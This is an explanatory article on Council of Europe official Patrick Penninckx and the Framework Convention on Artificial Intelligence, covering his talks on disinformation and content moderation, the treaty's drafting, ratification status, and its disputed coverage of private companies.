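# Patrick Penninckx and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

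## Penninckx's career and his approach to digital technology

Patrick Penninckx (born 1959) is a Belgian former civil servant of the Council of Europe, the 46-state human rights organisation in Strasbourg. From 2014 until his retirement he headed the department that handled the organisation's work on media freedom, data protection, cybercrime and artificial intelligence. During those years the organisation wrote the world's first treaty on AI, and Penninckx was one of the officials who presented that work to internet governance forums, technology companies, journalists and public relations firms.

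Penninckx had no vote on the treaty. State delegates negotiated the text, and national governments and parliaments decide whether to accept it. The Council of Europe's conference biography, *Patrick Penninckx*, introduces him as an "outspoken public speaker" who promotes the organisation's values and achievements, and his talks are best read with that role in mind. They are good evidence of how a senior official explained the treaty and which dangers he put first, but they have no authority on what it means in law.

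### The Council of Europe and its legal instruments

People regularly mistake the Council of Europe for a part of the European Union. Hanne Juncher, one of its directors, opened a talk on AI by telling an African and OECD audience that the two are "quite distinct" (Juncher, 2024, *OECD-African Union (AU) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue*). The EU has 27 member states and can pass regulations that apply directly in all of them. The Council of Europe includes those 27 states and 19 others, among them the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It cannot legislate for its members, but it drafts treaties that each state can choose to join.

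The European Convention on Human Rights is the one treaty that every member state of the Council of Europe must accept. It dates from 1950 and guarantees rights such as free expression, private life and a fair trial. A person who thinks a state has violated one of these rights can bring a case against it at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts, and the state must comply with the judgment. In 2019 Penninckx's department at the Council of Europe put the number of people the Convention protected at 830 million. That count included Russia, which the organisation expelled in March 2022.

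A convention is a treaty that binds the states that have formally agreed to it by ratifying it. A recommendation is non-binding advice from the Committee of Ministers, the body in which the member governments sit. Declarations are also non-binding. The department made this distinction in the 2019 comments, which separated the conventions on data protection, cybercrime, child sexual exploitation and biomedicine from a much larger body of non-binding standards. Everything the organisation had written specifically about algorithms by then was non-binding.

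The first international treaty on AI is the organisation's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024 (EuroDIG, *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights*, 2024). The treaty sets general duties, which each ratifying state carries out through its own law.

### Career

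Penninckx trained as a social and community worker, took a degree in political and social sciences at Leuven, and spent five years as an officer of the International Young Christian Workers in Brussels. According to the Council of Europe's *Curriculum Vitae* for him, dated August 2020, he joined the organisation in 1989 and worked for eleven years in its youth and sport directorate, largely on education and training. He moved to political affairs, chaired the Staff Committee, ran the human resources policy division from 2003 to 2005, and then advised the Secretary General. From 2009 to 2014 he was executive secretary of the Pompidou Group, through which governments cooperate on drug policy, and also advised on the Council of Europe's internal reform.

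None of these jobs was technical. He came to digital policy at about 55, as an administrator, which is probably why his talks focus on institutions and citizens and rarely cover how AI systems work.

In late 2020, Leblanc's interview for the news service Agence Europe, *For Patrick Penninckx, Head of Council of Europe Information Society Department*, presented him as the likely successor to Harlem Désir as media freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). On 4 December, however, the ministers of the OSCE (2020) chose Teresa Ribeiro, and Penninckx stayed in Strasbourg.

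His department was still called the Information Society Department in September 2023. By 21 May 2024, four days after the treaty was adopted, it had become the Digital Development and Governance Department, the name on the title slide of *Council of Europe Digital Partnership* (Penninckx, 2024).

Penninckx no longer holds his Council of Europe post. The organisation's chart of 1 September 2024, *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (Council of Europe, 2024), lists him as head of department. Its chart of 1 February 2025 lists Matthias Kloth, a lawyer, as head of the department, which had been renamed again, to Digital Governance and Sport. Kloth was still listed in the chart of June 2026. Penninckx mentioned having retired when Vercamer (2025), in *Interview with Patrick Penninckx*, asked him why he had taken on a new voluntary post. By then he was the unpaid secretary general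 of the European Seniors' Union, an association in the political family of the centre-right European People's Party. He does not speak for the Council of Europe in that role.

### AI as a problem of expression and trust

The fullest early statement of Penninckx's approach is *Council of Europe action in the field of Information Society* (Penninckx, 2019), a set of slides for a meeting of ICCO, the international association of public relations consultants, in Rome on 6 June 2019. He spent most of the talk on journalism, covering murdered reporters, government shutdowns of media outlets, the collapse of advertising revenue, and over fifty judgments on free expression from the Strasbourg court in the previous year. He presented AI as another change affecting the media. Under the heading "New technologies shape reality", he listed three developments: platforms personalise information according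 to what they predict a user will like, users end up in "filter bubbles" where they see little that they would disagree with, and social media companies remove content automatically.

The two slides before that one concern trust in the media, and list polarisation and ideological echo chambers among the signs of its erosion. This was a common diagnosis in 2019, but later research has not supported the filter-bubble part of it. In 2022, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reviewed the research and found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. It also found that echo chambers are much rarer than people assume. The worry about automated removal has held up better because it depends on whether platforms delete lawful posts, not on any theory of how audiences behave.

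Near the end, Penninckx listed the organisation's responses to AI as of June 2019. A study of algorithms and human rights had looked for regulatory options. That February, the Committee of Ministers had adopted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes. The ministers were concerned that software that learns a person's habits can steer opinions and choices, including political ones, without the person noticing. A recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems was in draft. The last item, a single bullet point, was a request from the foreign ministers to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The Framework Convention grew out of that request.

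Two of the slides bear the title "Addressing Information Disorder", without a definition. The term comes from a report that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe in 2017, and it covers three kinds of material:

- misinformation, which is false but which people share without meaning harm;
- disinformation, which is false and which people spread knowingly in order to do harm;
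- malinformation, which is true but which people publish in order to do harm, for instance by leaking private messages.

None of these is a legal category. Unlawful speech is whatever a country's law prohibits, such as defamation or incitement to violence, and it only partly overlaps with information disorder. A relative who passes on a wrong polling date has spread misinformation but, in most countries, has committed no offence. A leaked medical record can be completely accurate and still be unlawful to publish. The distinction matters for AI because a rule requiring platforms to remove illegal content would cover very different posts from one requiring them to remove false content.

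Penninckx kept returning to this theme. The Agence Europe interview quotes him in its headline: "The media world has become a jungle". The Council of Europe's *Online seminar "Is Disinformation threating Freedom of Speech?"* (2021) reports that he spoke about information disorder and growing distrust of the media at an April 2021 seminar of the Portuguese presidency of the Council of the EU (an EU institution, separate from the Council of Europe). A year later he gave visitors a talk on what disinformation does to democracy. The Council of Europe's *Disinformation in the digital age* (2022) lists the remedies as studies and recommendations, better internet governance, cooperation with business, and information literacy. Council of Europe staff wrote both notices, so the wording is theirs. Still, the list is close to the one in Rome and contains no new prohibition on speech.

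### False election content

Automated removal of false election content may protect democracy but limit free expression. The Council of Europe had this issue on its agenda. According to the Rome slides, a meeting with internet companies twelve days later would cover algorithms in content moderation, including the handling of false material during election campaigns.

Suppose thousands of accounts falsely claim, three days before a vote, that polling stations in one city will close at noon. Voters who believe this may stay at home. Human moderators cannot read every post in time, so the platform uses a classifier, a program that scores how likely each post is to be a false claim about voting, and deletes posts that score above a threshold.

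The case for using a classifier to delete false claims about how to vote rests on the right to free elections, which a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to hold. A correction that arrives after the polls have closed does not help the people who stayed away. The case against it starts with the legitimate posts that would also be deleted. In an invented example, 1 per cent of a million posts about the election, or 10,000, make false claims about how to vote. If the classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it deletes 9,500 false posts and 19,800 others, so about two thirds of the deleted posts should have stayed up. The same pattern holds generally: when false posts are rare, even an accurate filter deletes mostly legitimate ones, including satire, honest questions, and posts by journalists who quote the rumour to refute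 it. A higher threshold spares more of these posts but also lets more false ones through.

Penninckx addressed content moderation most directly in June 2021, in a keynote to EuroDIG, a yearly European forum on internet governance. In the live transcript, EuroDIG's *Keynote 01 2021* (2021), he calls it "a necessary tool" and immediately raises its risks to freedom of thought, expression and assembly. Platforms, he said, can inform public opinion as never before, but can just as easily spread falsehoods and exploit people's fears through manipulative microtargeting (messages tailored to small groups using personal data). He wanted states to recognise that platforms act as curators and editors and to give them matching responsibilities, with companies' self-regulation complementing the law.

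Under this approach, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights clearly applies if a government orders the removal of the polling-station rumour. The order must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society, which means, among other things, that no milder measure would be enough. A label on the post, or a notice from the electoral authority at the top of everyone's feed, might be enough.

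The legal position is less clear when a platform acts on its own terms of service, as it usually does. The Convention binds states, so a company that deletes a post does not violate it. Penninckx replied in 2021 that states must secure Convention rights for everyone within their jurisdiction, online as well as offline, so a government cannot ignore the problem. But the guidance on what a government has to do comes mostly from recommendations. The 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries, which he listed in Rome, is not binding on companies. It calls for them to provide human review where appropriate because automated tools are poor at reading context.

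He did not say how many wrongful deletions are acceptable for the sake of a cleaner election, or who should decide that under time pressure. His slide on "balancing rights" has laws against terrorism, hate speech, defamation and blasphemy on one side and laws that protect expression, whistle-blowers and journalists on the other, with nothing about how to weigh them. Appeals are the standard safeguard, but they help little if a candidate's post is restored a week after the vote. Automated removal works much better for narrow, checkable claims (the date, the place, the opening hours) than for contested ones, such as allegations that a candidate took bribes. For contested claims, I think the free-expression half of his argument weighs against automated removal altogether.

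He has stayed involved with the subject in retirement. An undated speaker page, Boussias Events' *Patrick Penninckx*, advertises a talk by him on disinformation that was to cover a forthcoming convention against foreign influence. Such a treaty would be legally binding, whereas for years he had been able to offer mainly advice.

### The wider question of 2023

By 2023 he was looking beyond the media to society as a whole. On 19 June he gave another EuroDIG keynote, in Tampere, Finland, to an audience with many young participants. Penninckx (2023) told them that people have to decide "what type of society we want to create" and what part digital technology should play in it, according to the live transcript that EuroDIG published as *Patrick Penninckx*. He presented the Council of Europe's work on AI as the latest step in a series. The Council had responded to automated processing of personal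 data with one convention and to the misuse of networks with another, and was now working on AI, which brought both hopes and "darker sides".

He also greeted the Ukrainians in the hall and warned that the digital environment would increasingly become part of warfare and of the polarisation of societies. This danger differs from a filter bubble because a recommender system narrows what people read as a by-product of a business, whereas a state at war floods a neighbour's networks on purpose, and media literacy or dialogue with companies will not stop it. Penninckx said only that "we need to be able to stand against that". He did not describe the society he had in mind beyond the organisation's three standing values of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. His keynote made a case for having rules, but people who accept all of it could still disagree about every clause of a treaty.

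A month later he reported on the summit that the organisation's heads of state and government had held in Reykjavík in May. *The Council of Europe after the Reykjavik Summit* (Penninckx, 2023), a slide deck, consists largely of quotations from the leaders' declaration, so here he was plainly relaying their views. One of its 44 slides is about AI, and it includes their promise to finish the Framework Convention "as a priority".

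Penninckx also addressed the environment that year. He moderated a workshop on the environmental footprint of digital technology, transcribed in EuroDIG's *Building cross-stakeholder awareness and understanding of the direct and indirect environmental impacts* (2023), and a panel on AI and the environment in Kyoto, described in the Council of Europe's *Networking session on "Artificial Intelligence and Environment" at the UN IGF 2023* (2023). Because a moderator mostly asks questions, the sessions show what he wanted on the agenda more than what he thought, though he did say at the workshop that there are no human rights without functioning ecosystems.

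Penninckx made his most specific remark about how AI does harm after he had left. In a chapter on older people for the Martens Centre's *Generations Together* (2025), he observed that surveys and digital research often leave out people over 74, and that AI systems trained on such data risk reinforcing their exclusion. Following the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, he supported collecting data that includes them. He had already raised the inclusion of older people at EuroDIG in 2021, when he praised the forum's youth programme and suggested that it might one day hold a "SeniorDIG" as well.

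## How the treaty was made, and in what sense it is binding and global

Penninckx made his fullest case for the treaty on 21 May 2024, four days after its adoption, at a Strasbourg workshop for digital companies and their associations. His slides, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Penninckx, 2024), subtitled "Global Instrument for AI governance", covered the treaty's history, its main duties and its relation to EU law.

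The slides are good evidence of what Penninckx chose to present to an industry audience and in what order, but they leave out what he said aloud, which points he hedged and how he answered questions. Much of the text is in the formal language of the Council of Europe, and his staff may have drafted it. The slides therefore show which claims he was willing to endorse publicly, but they are weak evidence of what he privately thought of the treaty.

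The Council of Europe (2026) makes the best-known claim about the treaty, calling it the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" of its kind. Penninckx wrote more modestly of "pioneering global legally binding standards", and he was describing the organisation's treaties on data protection, bioethics and cybercrime as well as the one on AI.

### From feasibility study to signature

The process Penninckx summarised took nearly five years. In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do the feasibility work the foreign ministers had requested and to outline what a legal framework might contain. The speaker who opened CAHAI's first session for the Council of Europe counted nearly two hundred ethical charters on AI worldwide, up from four or five in 2006, and argued that such self-regulation did not address some of the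 problems.

In December 2020 CAHAI recommended a new binding convention over a non-binding text or a revision of older treaties, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a study based partly on interviews with people involved in the talks. A public consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses and broad support for a binding text, though some companies and technical experts worried that rigid rules would stifle innovation. In December 2021 CAHAI published the list of elements on which the treaty was based.

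The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022 to negotiate the text. Its first year was slow, largely because of the EU. The European Commission was still steering the EU AI Act through the legislative process, and Hoxtell found that its officials deliberately held up the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. That May, leaders at the Reykjavík summit promised to finish the treaty, a promise Penninckx quoted again on these slides. The committee agreed the text unanimously on 14 March 2024, the ministers adopted it on 17 May, and the first states signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

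Only the 46 member states could vote in CAI, but Hoxtell concluded that the Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the negotiations. Penninckx's department supplied the secretariat (the staff who prepare meetings, write minutes and give legal advice).

At a EuroDIG session in June 2024, Schneider recalled "hard fights" over whether to write a European treaty built on the European Convention on Human Rights or one that would attract other countries. He said that he and the secretariat both wanted global reach because companies outside Europe develop most AI systems. Critics had attacked him in the media for being too accommodating to non-European states. At the same session, Mario Hernández Ramos, who had led Spain's delegation, thanked three members of the secretariat by first name. Penninckx was not among them, which suggests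 that he supervised the work and left the drafting to others.

CAI's mandate ended in December 2025, and its successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), first met on 15–17 April 2026. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) names Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, so people who negotiated the treaty are still in charge of promoting it.

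### What "binding" means

Before the Framework Convention, almost all international texts specifically about AI were voluntary. The table compares the treaty with three instruments that people often mention alongside it. The OECD figures are from Hoxtell, and the number for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, is from the 2019 speech.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who has accepted it | Subject |
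|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | None | 38 OECD members, 10 other states and the EU | AI |
| EU AI Act | Binding and directly applicable | The 27 EU states | AI |
| Convention 108 | Binding on its Parties | 55 countries by 2019 | Automated processing of personal data |
| Framework Convention | Binding on its Parties once in force | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | AI, where it affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

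Penninckx was right that the treaty is a binding kind of instrument, but it will create duties for its Parties only when it enters into force, and it still has too few ratifications for that. Until then, general treaty law requires signatories only to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, said at the EuroDIG session that the treaty requires each Party to achieve a result but lets it choose the means. He compared this to requiring a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour or the length of its tail. One Party might pass a new AI law, while another might rely on its existing discrimination and privacy law plus some instructions to ministries.

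The treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) published as number 225 in its treaty series, requires each Party to create or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. The Parties also meet in a Conference of the Parties, where they discuss problems in applying the treaty, can recommend how to interpret it, and can consider amendments. Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and submit further reports after that.

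The treaty creates no court and sets no fines. Parties that disagree about its meaning must try to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. A person harmed by an AI system cannot bring a case under the treaty in Strasbourg, because the European Court of Human Rights rules only on the European Convention on Human Rights. One of the people Hoxtell interviewed suggested that the Court might still draw on the treaty's explanatory report, but that influence would be indirect.

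The more important gap is in checking what states do. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, notes that the treaty does not define a procedure for independent review, so the Conference of the Parties will have to design one. The first Parties will have to decide how strict to make reporting, since strict rules would improve compliance but might deter governments that have not yet joined. If the Conference only collected reports that states wrote about themselves, the treaty would be little stronger in practice than the OECD principles.

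The lack of penalties is a weaker objection than it seems, because the Framework Convention's principles could become enforceable in countries that turn them into domestic law. Convention 108 has no court or fines of its own either, but, as Asena Soydaş points out in *Three facts about the Council of Europe's international negotiations* (2024), it became the backbone of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. That regulation does carry fines. This process took decades for data protection, however, and the new treaty cannot make a reluctant parliament act faster.

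### How global the treaty is

The subtitle of Penninckx's slides calls the treaty a global instrument. He supported this by noting that non-member states can join and that eleven of them "actively and constructively participated" in the negotiations. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the other six were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See.

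Both facts are correct, but negotiating a treaty does not commit a state to anything. A state that signs declares an intention to join, and it becomes a Party only when it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's official treaty table, lists Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay as having signed by late October 2026. At that date, the other six non-member negotiators had not signed, and none of the eleven had ratified.

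Only the EU has ratified the treaty so far. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the ratification on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted sixteen countries and the EU as signatories in September 2025. The four countries that have signed since then (Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania) are all Council of Europe members, so their signatures have not extended the treaty's reach beyond the organisation.

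The treaty did not enter into force in 2025 or early 2026, although some unofficial websites say it did. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three further months have passed, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. If the fifth ratification came on 10 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

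The EU's ratification counts towards the five needed, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the 27 EU states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the fifteen other members that have signed, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. This is achievable, since a few small states could supply the three, but their ratifications would bring the treaty into force without making it any more global.

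Until the treaty enters into force, only member states, the EU and the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate it can sign. After that, the Committee of Ministers can invite any other country to join if all existing Parties agree. Penninckx's statement that the treaty is "open to non-member States" is therefore already true for Mexico, but Brazil or South Korea would have to wait.

The Council of Europe's record gives some reason for optimism. Its 2001 cybercrime treaty had 68 Parties on five continents by January 2024, by Soydaş's count. Officials from Brazil, Cameroon, Cabo Verde and Ghana attended the first CDNET meeting as observers, and South Korea and Egypt sent guests, though none of these countries had negotiated the treaty. But the United States, the most important country outside the Council, is becoming less involved. GPPi thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify the treaty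 under the Trump administration and warns that other governments may follow its example. The Council of Europe listed only one American participant at the April 2026 meeting, an economic assistant from the US observer office in Strasbourg. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

The negotiators also accepted weaker rules so that more states could join. Fairchild said that Canada tried to keep the text usable for as many states as possible. He added that treaties normally raise existing national standards, but most countries had no national AI law to build on. According to Hoxtell, Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments accepted the weaker rules because they preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few would join, and the AI Act would bind them anyway. Civil society groups warned that the result might be a declaration of principles with little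 force. The compromise makes sense only if the non-European states it was meant to attract ratify the treaty.

### Civil society and the drafting group

Penninckx told the companies that there had been "extensive involvement of civil society, academia and industry representatives" in both CAHAI and CAI. He put the number of non-state observers at 68, but his slide lists a little over fifty, including Human Rights Watch, AlgorithmWatch, several lawyers' associations and the European trade union confederation. Of these, 24 are companies and associations that the Council of Europe lists as its digital partners, including ICCO, the public relations body he had addressed in Rome in 2019.

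The description is fair for CAHAI. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes, who strongly criticized the later process, acknowledge in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that civil society observers took part in all of CAHAI's meetings for two years.

In September 2022 the United States proposed that only potential Parties to the treaty should sit in the drafting group of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), and Canada and the United Kingdom agreed. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as an observer, says that the committee never formally approved the proposal but that the minutes presented it as approved. The committee argued about this when it met again on 11–13 January 2023. Slovenia and Austria spoke in favour of using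 outside expertise, and a reversal looked possible. Then the UK and the EU suggested keeping the closed group, and the other countries accepted this.

According to a report by the news outlet Euractiv, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the reason was that the United States wanted to keep countries' negotiating positions from becoming public. Officials explained more fully to Hoxtell that a smaller group would work faster, that delegates would speak more candidly, and that positions had already been leaking. These reasons are ordinary in diplomacy but hard to reconcile with a treaty about democracy. As the Verfassungsblog article points out, the Council of Europe had modernised its data protection treaty without such secrecy.

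The episode involves Penninckx's department because the secretariat writes the minutes. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the United States had put pressure on the secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature. The ICC account confirms the problem with the minutes but does not mention pressure, and neither account names Penninckx. The allegation is unproven, though plausible because the secretariat wanted a global treaty.

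Observers still had some influence. They could attend the plenary meetings and comment on drafts in writing, though Soydaş reports that they could not see which country had proposed which change. They had little time, and confidentiality rules stopped them from consulting their own members properly. Even so, Hoxtell credits them with helping secure the requirement to assess AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, one of the treaty's more concrete duties.

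The phrase "extensive involvement" therefore accurately describes how many organisations attended, but it is misleading about who wrote the text. Penninckx's slides do not mention the closed drafting group. When the treaty opened for signature, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, made a stronger claim. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* quotes her crediting an "open and inclusive approach", which is hard to reconcile with the events of January 2023.

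### The partnership with companies

The drafting group also excluded companies, but they had less reason to mind. Hoxtell found that firms saw early on that the treaty would set principles for governments to interpret and would not directly impose new duties on companies, even while states were still arguing over how far it should cover the private sector. Companies' attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023.

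Companies also had another route to the Council of Europe. In November 2017 it exchanged letters with a group of technology companies and trade associations, committing both sides to regular cooperation on human rights online. By 2024 the partners included Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. The workshop at which Penninckx presented the treaty was part of this partnership, and he ended by telling the companies that future cooperation would cover AI.

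The Council of Europe has good reason for such contacts, because it has no legal power over companies and can directly influence them only by persuasion. NGOs have a standing channel to the Council, the Conference of INGOs, which also sent representatives to CAI, so the partnership alone does not show that companies were treated better. The risk is that a company can cite the cooperation as evidence of good conduct without having accepted any enforceable duty.

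The partnership has continued since Penninckx left office. In October 2026 the Council of Europe and Microsoft signed an agreement in Strasbourg on AI and responsible technological development (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The agreement does not make Microsoft subject to the treaty, which can impose duties on a company only through the law of a state or the EU.

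## Which uses of AI the treaty covers and which it exempts

On a May 2024 slide, Penninckx wrote that the treaty "applies to both public and private sectors" and has "limited exemptions" for national security and for research and development. He listed national defence separately, as outside the Council of Europe's remit. The claim about the two sectors is true, but it obscures how much less the treaty requires of states where companies are concerned. "Limited" fairly describes the research exemption but understates the breadth of the national security exemption.

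Article 3 sets the treaty's scope. The table summarises its paragraphs, based on the treaty text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

| Who or what uses the AI | What the treaty requires of a Party |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and private actors working on their behalf | Apply the treaty in full |
| All other private actors | "Address risks and impacts", and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's duties or by taking other measures |
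| Activities that protect national security interests | No duty to apply the treaty, on the understanding that the activities respect international law and democratic institutions |
| Research and development on systems not yet available for use | No duty to apply the treaty, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | Nothing |

The treaty covers only AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a program that schedules lift maintenance falls outside it. It defines AI as the OECD does, as a system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) contrasts such systems with simpler software that carries out rules written entirely by people. A benefits office's use of a fixed formula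 is therefore outside the treaty, even if the formula is unfair.

There is little to consult on the treaty's meaning besides the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, asked the secretariat for the negotiating record while writing *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It replied that the preparatory documents, including the positions of individual states, are not public.

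### Public authorities and their contractors

The explanatory report gives "public authority" a wide meaning that includes public bodies at every level, from ministries to municipalities, and private persons who exercise official powers. The treaty also covers companies working under a public contract, so a government cannot escape its duties by outsourcing. Stoyanova points out that this follows the general law of state responsibility, under which a state answers for its own organs, for bodies it empowers to exercise public authority, and for anyone who acts on its instructions. She sees some uncertainty about what counts as acting on a state's behalf. A company that runs a prison is an easy case, while a private school that receives some public money is harder.

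If a city police force rents face recognition software from a vendor to find theft suspects in camera footage, the state must apply the whole treaty to both the police and the vendor. The police are a public authority, and the vendor works under contract to them. The state must have measures to assess the risks to privacy and equality, document how the police use the system, and handle complaints from people the software wrongly identifies. It must also consider whether a ban on the system is necessary, but the treaty does not require one.

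How the treaty treats an AI system depends on who uses it and why. If a vendor sells software to a shopping centre, the treaty's weaker rule for private actors applies. If the police use the same software to look for foreign spies, the national security exemption may apply. According to the explanatory report, the treaty covers ordinary policing, including work against threats to public security, but only if national security interests are not at stake. A terrorism investigation could therefore be either covered or exempt.

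### The dispute over private companies

Stoyanova found that the June 2022 draft and its early 2023 revision applied to AI activities by public and private actors alike. Those drafts also gave affected people specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The negotiators removed both features from the July 2023 draft.

The dispute over whether the treaty should cover private companies was sharpest at the plenary meeting of 23–26 January 2024. The United States, supported by Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to limit the treaty's obligations to public bodies. According to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), these governments threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. They proposed an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government chose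 to include them. The EU proposed an "opt-out", which would cover companies unless a government chose to exclude them. The European Commission wanted the treaty to match the EU AI Act, which applies directly to companies, as closely as possible.

A government that wanted to leave companies out would have to refuse publicly under an opt-out, but could simply do nothing under an opt-in. The compromise of March 2024 has no default. Every Party must do something about companies and declare which route it will take, but it can choose the route and change its mind at any time. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian, had followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. In her report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she complained that the drafting group, which excluded observers like her, had settled the scope at the last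 stage. The plenary then had no time for a meaningful debate.

All five governments that wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies have since signed it, but none has ratified it. *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024), a Global Governance Institute commentary published days after the compromise, expressed doubt that the US Senate would ratify even the weaker text.

### What a state owes when it chooses "other measures"

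Chapters II to VI set out the treaty's duties on principles, remedies and risk management. A Party that applies these chapters to companies must, for instance, ensure effective safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. A Party that instead chooses "other appropriate measures" has no such specific duty for companies. It must still address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it may not weaken its existing human rights obligations.

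Critics call this an opt-in because the treaty's full duties apply to companies only if a government chooses. ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, which dozens of NGOs signed before the final round of talks, warned that the treaty would give companies a "blank check". In April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously adopted an opinion that called the unequal treatment of the public and private sectors "a significant loophole". The opinion noted that private firms develop and deploy many AI systems and urged all member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify it.

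Babická and Giacomin, two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, objected in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report clarifies what the "other appropriate measures" might be. The explanatory report does offer some clarification, but it makes matters worse. According to the report, a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or even voluntary measures.

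Penninckx does not appear to have answered these critics in public. The closest thing to an official reply is an unsigned page where the Council of Europe describes "two modalities" for the private sector and stresses that states must respect their international obligations under either. The Council of Europe goes further in the explanatory report, where addressing a risk means taking measures against it, not just acknowledging it. On this reading, "blank check" is an exaggeration, because a government that did nothing about companies would break the treaty.

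Stoyanova also partly defends the text. She thinks the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but she finds the two options hard to tell apart because states have wide discretion over their measures under either one. She reads the clause as a duty to regulate companies, similar to European states' existing duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from abuse by private parties.

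She is right that the measures could look alike, but the options differ in what other governments can check. If a Party has applied the treaty's duties to companies, the Conference of the Parties can ask it where people can complain about a company's AI system. If the Party has chosen other measures, the Conference can ask only whether it has addressed the risks, and almost any government can find something to report. The European Convention on Human Rights also does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan, so the weaker option matters most in the countries the compromise was meant to attract.

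Suppose a woman applies for a job with a private employer in a state that has chosen other measures. The employer ranks applications with an AI system, and she suspects that it marked her down for a career gap spent caring for a child. The employer is not working for a public authority, so only the duty to address risks applies. The state cannot ignore hiring, because the explanatory report mentions recruitment among the uses whose impact governments should consider. But it could respond with a voluntary code for employers and otherwise rely on its existing discrimination law. She could sue under that law, but she would struggle to prove her case if the employer kept no record of how the system ranked applicants.

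If the state had applied the treaty's duties to companies, it would have needed measures to ensure that employers document the AI systems they use in hiring. Those measures would also have to give applicants a way to complain to an authority and, where appropriate, enough information to contest a decision. These duties have qualifications, and Article 14 requires remedies only "to the extent" that a state's other international obligations do, so an applicant would be better off but might still not get an answer.

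### The declarations so far

Three of the 21 signatories have declared how they will treat private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The other eighteen, including the five that wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies, do not have to do so until they ratify.

When Norway signed in September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Babická and Giacomin urged other signatories to follow its example. Ukraine instead chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025, in a declaration that repeats the treaty's wording without naming any measures. If other governments accept this as sufficient, states will be able to declare which option they have chosen without saying what they plan to do.

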